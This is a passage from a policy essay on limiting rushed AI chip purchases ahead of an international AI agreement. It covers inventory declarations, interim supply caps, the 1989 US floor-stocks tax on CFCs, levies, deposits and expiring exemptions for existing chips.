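These cases suggest that inspectors can spot a false declaration within months if the activity left physical traces, but that a hidden or forgotten stock may go undiscovered until someone inside the country finds it or reveals it. Chips leave no residue for a laboratory to analyse, but they have serial numbers, and most of the production records belong to companies outside the declaring country. Inspectors in South Africa, by contrast, had to rely on the country's own records.

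Chinese-made chips are the exception, because the factory, the buyer and the site can all be in China. For now, there are few such chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If that proportion grew, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as data centres.

Chips also age faster than chemical weapons. Albania's chemical agent was still dangerous after decades, whereas most chips hidden for six years would be worn out or badly outdated. A search as long as Libya's would therefore find mostly old hardware, but its owner could already have used it to train models.

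### Counting before there is a limit

Counting installed chips when talks open would remove most of the 13- or 25-month gap between the cutoff and the inventory in the earlier timeline. Negotiators could later choose that day as the cutoff and use a list made while memories and delivery notes were recent.

Declared inventories have precedents. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty in July 1991, more than three years before it entered into force, they attached detailed counts of their missiles. The counts described their forces in September 1990, so neither country could raise its count by building more missiles during the last months of the talks.

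Scher and colleagues suggest starting sooner still. In one possible sequence, the United States and China would first make limited declarations, then exchange confidential yearly reports on the location and capacity of the data centres behind their most consequential AI systems, before negotiating limits. Some tracking could also begin for unrelated reasons. Malaysia's trade minister said in an interview cited by Fortune (2025) that the United States had asked Malaysia in 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, to stop them from reaching China.

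One drawback of an early count is that buyers may take it as a sign that a limit is coming. If they expect a later count to set their allowance, they will buy more chips and perhaps overstate what they have. Announcing that the first count would also be the cutoff would remove the reason to buy, but it would start the argument over shares before governments had agreed to a limit. A count for export enforcement or power planning would be a weaker signal, since it would be useful even without an agreement. But it would also be a less reliable baseline, because nobody would have checked it for use in setting allowances.

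The second is secrecy. A register of sites, quantities and network links would show a rival what a country's military can compute and where. It would also be a list of targets. The MIRI draft counts the ability of others to disable chips if necessary as an advantage of gathering them together. START's negotiators addressed a similar worry by keeping site coordinates and diagrams confidential between the two governments. For chips, governments could exchange national totals first and addresses later.

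Governments could also seal the details with cryptographic hashes, as negotiators might do with a secret cutoff date. Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed in 2019 that nuclear states do something similar with their warhead inventories, opening the entries step by step as trust grew. For chips, each government would hash the entry for every site, including military ones, and hand over the hashes on an agreed day. Nobody could read the entries, and the government couldn't alter them afterwards. If an agreement came three years later, the government would open the entries one site at a time for inspectors to compare with factory and power records.

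A government can still seal a false list. One that left out a military site would have to stick to that omission, and one that expected a generous quota could list chips it didn't have and hope to buy them before anyone opened the entry. Requiring serial numbers would prevent most of these invented entries, because a government can't know the numbers of chips that nobody has made yet.

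## Limits on supply and levies on late purchases

Secret cutoff dates, past cutoff dates and inventories all require someone to establish when each chip arrived. Governments could avoid much of that work by limiting how many chips anyone can buy during negotiations, or by taking back the extra money that owners of exempt chips earn because chips are scarce.

### Holding back new chips during the talks

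An interim limit would restrict how many AI chips factories may make or deliver until the agreement takes effect. In this example, the limit begins when talks open and lasts for the 12 months before the cutoff, as in the earlier timeline. The table shows the exempt stock at the cutoff as a multiple of the stock when talks opened.

| Interim limit | If the stock would have doubled | If the stock would have tripled |
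|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Deliveries held at their rate on the first day | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Deliveries only replace worn-out chips | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Even the milder limit would leave the stock 15 to 30 percent smaller, which would more than offset a 10 percent rush.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues allows for something close to the stricter limit. The council that runs the agreement could cap the world's annual chip output at enough to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. The cap is meant to stop a country from building up capacity it could use after withdrawing. It would apply only once the agreement was in force, so negotiators would have to bring it forward to limit a rush before then. The cap could also be severe. If a fifth of chips wear out each year, replacing them takes a fifth of the output needed to double the stock, or a tenth of the output needed to triple it.

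Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could apply an interim limit to nearly all AI chips made outside China, because they have authority over TSMC and the three memory makers. The United States might do much of this alone, since its export rules stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei in 2020. The AI Futures Project mentions the Defense Production Act as a way to limit supply at home. This 1950 law lets the president direct industry, though presidents have mostly used it to increase production. China would have to restrain its own factories. If it refused, its companies would gain little ground in a year, because those factories still make few AI chips.

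Inspectors could check the limit by comparing what different factories produce. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If the memory makers ship eight million stacks and the packaging plants report 900,000 chips, enough memory for another 100,000 chips is unaccounted for. Under the MIRI draft, any plant that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Production of phone chips could continue, since AI chips are easy to recognise by their large memory and circuits for multiplying matrices.

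*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, claims a halt would be simple and need little monitoring. The claim comes from advocates of a halt, but Koopmanschap and Barten also think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today. They expect this to change if less advanced chips become enough for a violation.

A limit on starting new wafers would not reduce shipments for about 16 weeks, until the chips already in production had left the factory. A limit on deliveries would work immediately, but finished chips would pile up, and makers could ship them all if the talks failed.

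Announcing either limit in advance could start a rush. If governments said in March that they would cap deliveries from June, buyers would have three months to get chips that were about to become scarce. Limited memory supply would keep factories from making many more chips, but sellers could sell their stock and deliver later orders early, as Nvidia reportedly tried to do in October 2023. The limit should therefore start on the day governments announce it. In the purchase model, the limit leaves g (the share of use an exempt chip keeps) unchanged and raises m (how much more each unit of use earns), so g × m rises and companies would want chips more, though they would find fewer to buy.

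### Standstill proposals and their costs

No government seems to have proposed an interim limit tied to negotiations. The closest proposal in Congress is a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes the bill, it would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. That would restrict chip buyers rather than chip factories, so chips made in Taiwan could still go to other countries unless the export ban covered them.

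*We need a hardware moratorium now* (Knaan Harpaz, 2026), a forum post by a software executive, calls for a full halt to making and selling chips for training clusters. Governments would enforce it by withholding lithography machines and making agreements with chip factories. Withholding new machines would work slowly because installed ones can keep printing chips for decades.

Knaan Harpaz puts the cost in the trillions of dollars and thinks it worth paying. A temporary limit would cost less. If companies spend $500 billion a year on chips, a year of replacement-only deliveries would prevent about $400 billion of sales, and more if spending was still growing. Chipmakers' shares would fall too. On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, Nvidia's shares fell 3 percent, AMD's 4 percent and Intel's 6 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia,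 AMD and Intel* (2026). The essay didn't propose limiting chip production, so an actual limit would probably make the shares fall further.

The harm to ordinary AI services is harder to judge. Installed chips would keep running, and an analyst at SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that a pause in developing new models would not materially slow AI companies' growth. But such a pause would free training chips to serve customers, which a halt in chip supply would not do. Under a halt, services could expand only through better software or by taking chips from training, and prices would rise if demand grew faster than capacity. Weather forecasting, medical imaging and scientific computing use the same chips, so a halt would harm them too.

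The hardwired pause partly addresses this objection by letting factories make inference-only chips. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one that already exists, the HC1 from the Toronto startup Taalas. The chip has a small Meta model of 8 billion parameters permanently built in. It needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so making it would avoid both main bottlenecks. Taalas claims, based on its own tests, that the chip runs the model 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200. At 8 billion parameters per chip, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 chips.

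Customers also have little use for a chip with a built-in model once a better model comes out. Eichengreen and colleagues argue that this would matter less during a pause, when developers were not training new frontier models. But factories would still need time to switch to making inference-only chips, so these chips would do little for services in the first months of an interim limit.

A supply limit would also leave fewer unused chips if an agreement later collapsed. The AI Futures Project warns that idle computing power could then lead to very fast AI progress, and its *Plan A* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to discourage either side from breaking the agreement. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that catching up quickly after a pause would increase total risk. The paper models a lab that pauses development while its computing power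 keeps growing, then catches up quickly. In its main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 to the measure of accumulated risk during the wait but reduces it by 0.20 later. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the total. The result assumes that the danger of each advance grows only in proportion to the speed of progress. If it grows faster, catching up quickly could add risk, and the case for limiting supply is stronger.

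An interim limit would benefit chip owners immediately, because it would make their chips scarce even before an agreement. The largest cloud companies would gain most. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that leading developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulation restrained them. The United States faced a similar problem when it rationed CFCs.

### The American tax on stored CFCs

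In August 1988 the EPA issued rules to cut CFC production and imports by half through tradable allowances, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*. Existing producers and importers got the allowances free and stood to make large extra profits as CFCs became scarcer and prices rose. Congress taxed the chemicals in 1989, partly to recover those profits.

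The tax on each chemical depended on how much it damaged the ozone layer. The rate started at $1.37 a pound for CFC-12 and about $1.10 for CFC-113, which does 80 percent as much damage. A chip levy could similarly charge per H100-equivalent.

Taxing only new sales by makers and importers would have rewarded traders who stocked up beforehand. Congress therefore added a floor-stocks tax, a charge on goods that traders already hold when a tax begins or rises. According to an official notice reprinted by Tax Notes, it fell on anyone, other than the maker or importer, who held the chemicals for sale or for use in further manufacture. Makers and importers instead paid the ordinary tax when they sold or used their stock. In later years, holders paid the difference between the old and new rates.

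| 1 January | Tax on a pound of CFC-12 | Charge on a pound already held |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.37 | $1.37 |
| 1991 | $1.37 | None |
| 1992 | $1.67 | $0.30 |
| 1993 | $3.35 | $1.68 |
| 1994 | $4.35 | $1.00 |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $1.00 |

A note in the Internal Revenue Code shows that the law passed on 19 December 1989 and took effect on 1 January 1990. A trader who bought CFC-12 in those two weeks to avoid the tax would have gained nothing, because the floor-stocks tax applied to any still in storage on 1 January. The government also didn't need to know when the trader had bought it.

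No study seems to have measured how much hoarding this prevented. IRS figures show that in one year in the early 1990s, 1,032 filers paid the floor-stocks tax, which raised about 6 percent of the revenue from the whole chemical tax. The figures don't show how much those filers would have stored without the floor-stocks tax. Hoerner credits the chemical tax as a whole with helping to cut production well beyond what the Montreal Protocol required, but production limits and new substitutes were reducing production at the same time.

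The floor-stocks tax removed the profit from buying before a tax rise, but not any further profit from scarcity. Companies still stockpiled CFC-12 before production ended in 1995, and its price later rose by much more than the tax. The tax also did not cover gas that a company kept for its own use. A chip levy with the same exception would not cover most AI chips, since the big owners use their chips instead of selling them.

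### Charging for the scarcity premium

A levy on exempt chips would have to cover chips in use and take most of what they earn from scarcity. If it takes a share s of a chip's earnings under the agreement, a rush no longer pays when

$$(1-s)\,g\,m \le 1$$

With a full exemption and m at 2, the levy would be half the earnings. In the earlier example, it would reduce the chip's value from 97 to 83, which is what the chip costs. The buyer pays only if there is an agreement, so the same rate works whether the buyer puts the chance of an agreement at 10 percent or 90 percent.

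But nobody knows m in advance. If m turned out to be 1.5, a levy of half the earnings would leave owners with three quarters of what they would have earned without an agreement, and buyers who foresaw this would hold back. Governments could instead tax the amount by which a chip's hourly rental price exceeds a benchmark based on how quickly prices fell for earlier chips at the same age. This would be better than taxing only increases in the rental price, which would miss part of the premium because rental prices normally fall as a chip ages. If a chip's price stopped falling, there would be no increase to tax, yet its later earnings could be nearly double what they would otherwise have been.

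Another option is to collect a deposit on each chip sold. From the day talks opened, a buyer might pay $20,000 on top of the chip's price, to be refunded with interest if there was no agreement within two years and forfeited if there was. The deposit would cancel the expected premium of $20,000 in the earlier example, and a government building a secret reserve would also have to pay it unless it used smuggled or untaxed chips. A few sellers could collect almost all the deposits. The US government has already used Nvidia's position in this way, by demanding 25 percent of the proceeds as a condition of letting it sell H200s to China.

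Deposits would discourage a rush but let earlier owners keep their windfall. Recovering that windfall would require a levy on all installed chips, which would give owners a reason to hide them. Making payment a condition of the exemption would reduce that incentive, since a hidden chip could not then run lawfully.

The other objection is that no international body can collect such a tax. Each government would have to collect it, and one that wanted to attract data centres could charge less or quietly refund the money. No AI proposal seems to answer this, and the AI Futures Project only lists taxes among possible tools. The global minimum tax on company profits offers a partial answer, since it lets other countries collect what one country fails to charge, but governments have agreed to exempt American multinationals from much of it. Collecting deposits would take fewer tax authorities because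 so few companies sell the chips. But Chinese or Indian buyers would be unlikely to accept paying the American government, so governments would have to agree to send the money back to the buyer's country.

### Exemptions that run out

An exemption that shrinks or ends lowers g without any tax. The table shows this for the chip from the purchase model, which costs 83 and has three working years left when the agreement begins. The buyer again puts the chance of an agreement at 30 percent, and m stays at 2.

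| Exemption | Average g × m | Value of the chip today |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts until the chip wears out | 2.0 | 97 |
| Ends after two years | 1.7 | 93 |
| Falls by a third of the original use each year | 1.6 | 91 |
| Ends after one year | 1.1 | 84 |

Only the one-year exemption removes nearly all the reason to hurry, because most of a chip's earnings come early. The others may work less well than the table suggests, because as exemptions shrink, the remaining use becomes scarcer and m rises. If customers would spend the same total on exempt computing power no matter how little was available, cutting everyone's use by a third would raise earnings per unit by half, leaving g × m unchanged. A shrinking exemption therefore works best when customers have an alternative, such as the inference-only chips of the hardwired pause.

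The exemption should end on the same date for every chip. If it instead lasted four years from each chip's manufacture, a chip made just before the cutoff would have almost four years left, while a three-year-old chip would have only one. This would give buyers a reason to get the newest chips as late as possible before the cutoff.

If owners can't replace worn-out chips, a yearly reduction in the allowance also has to be faster than ordinary wear to have any effect. An allowance that falls by a fifth each year takes nothing from owners who lose a fifth of their chips each year anyway. To stop software progress from making the exempt stock more capable, computing power in use would have to fall by 28 percent a year if software improved at 30 percent of its former pace, and by two thirds a year at Barnett's lowest estimate of the full pace. Cuts that steep would disrupt ordinary services within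 a year or two unless the exemption shrank only for training.

Owners would ask for extensions as the end date approached, especially if customers still depended on the chips. If buyers thought a one-year exemption had an even chance of lasting until the chips wore out, the average g × m would rise from 1.1 to about 1.5, and a chip that cost 83 would be worth about 90.
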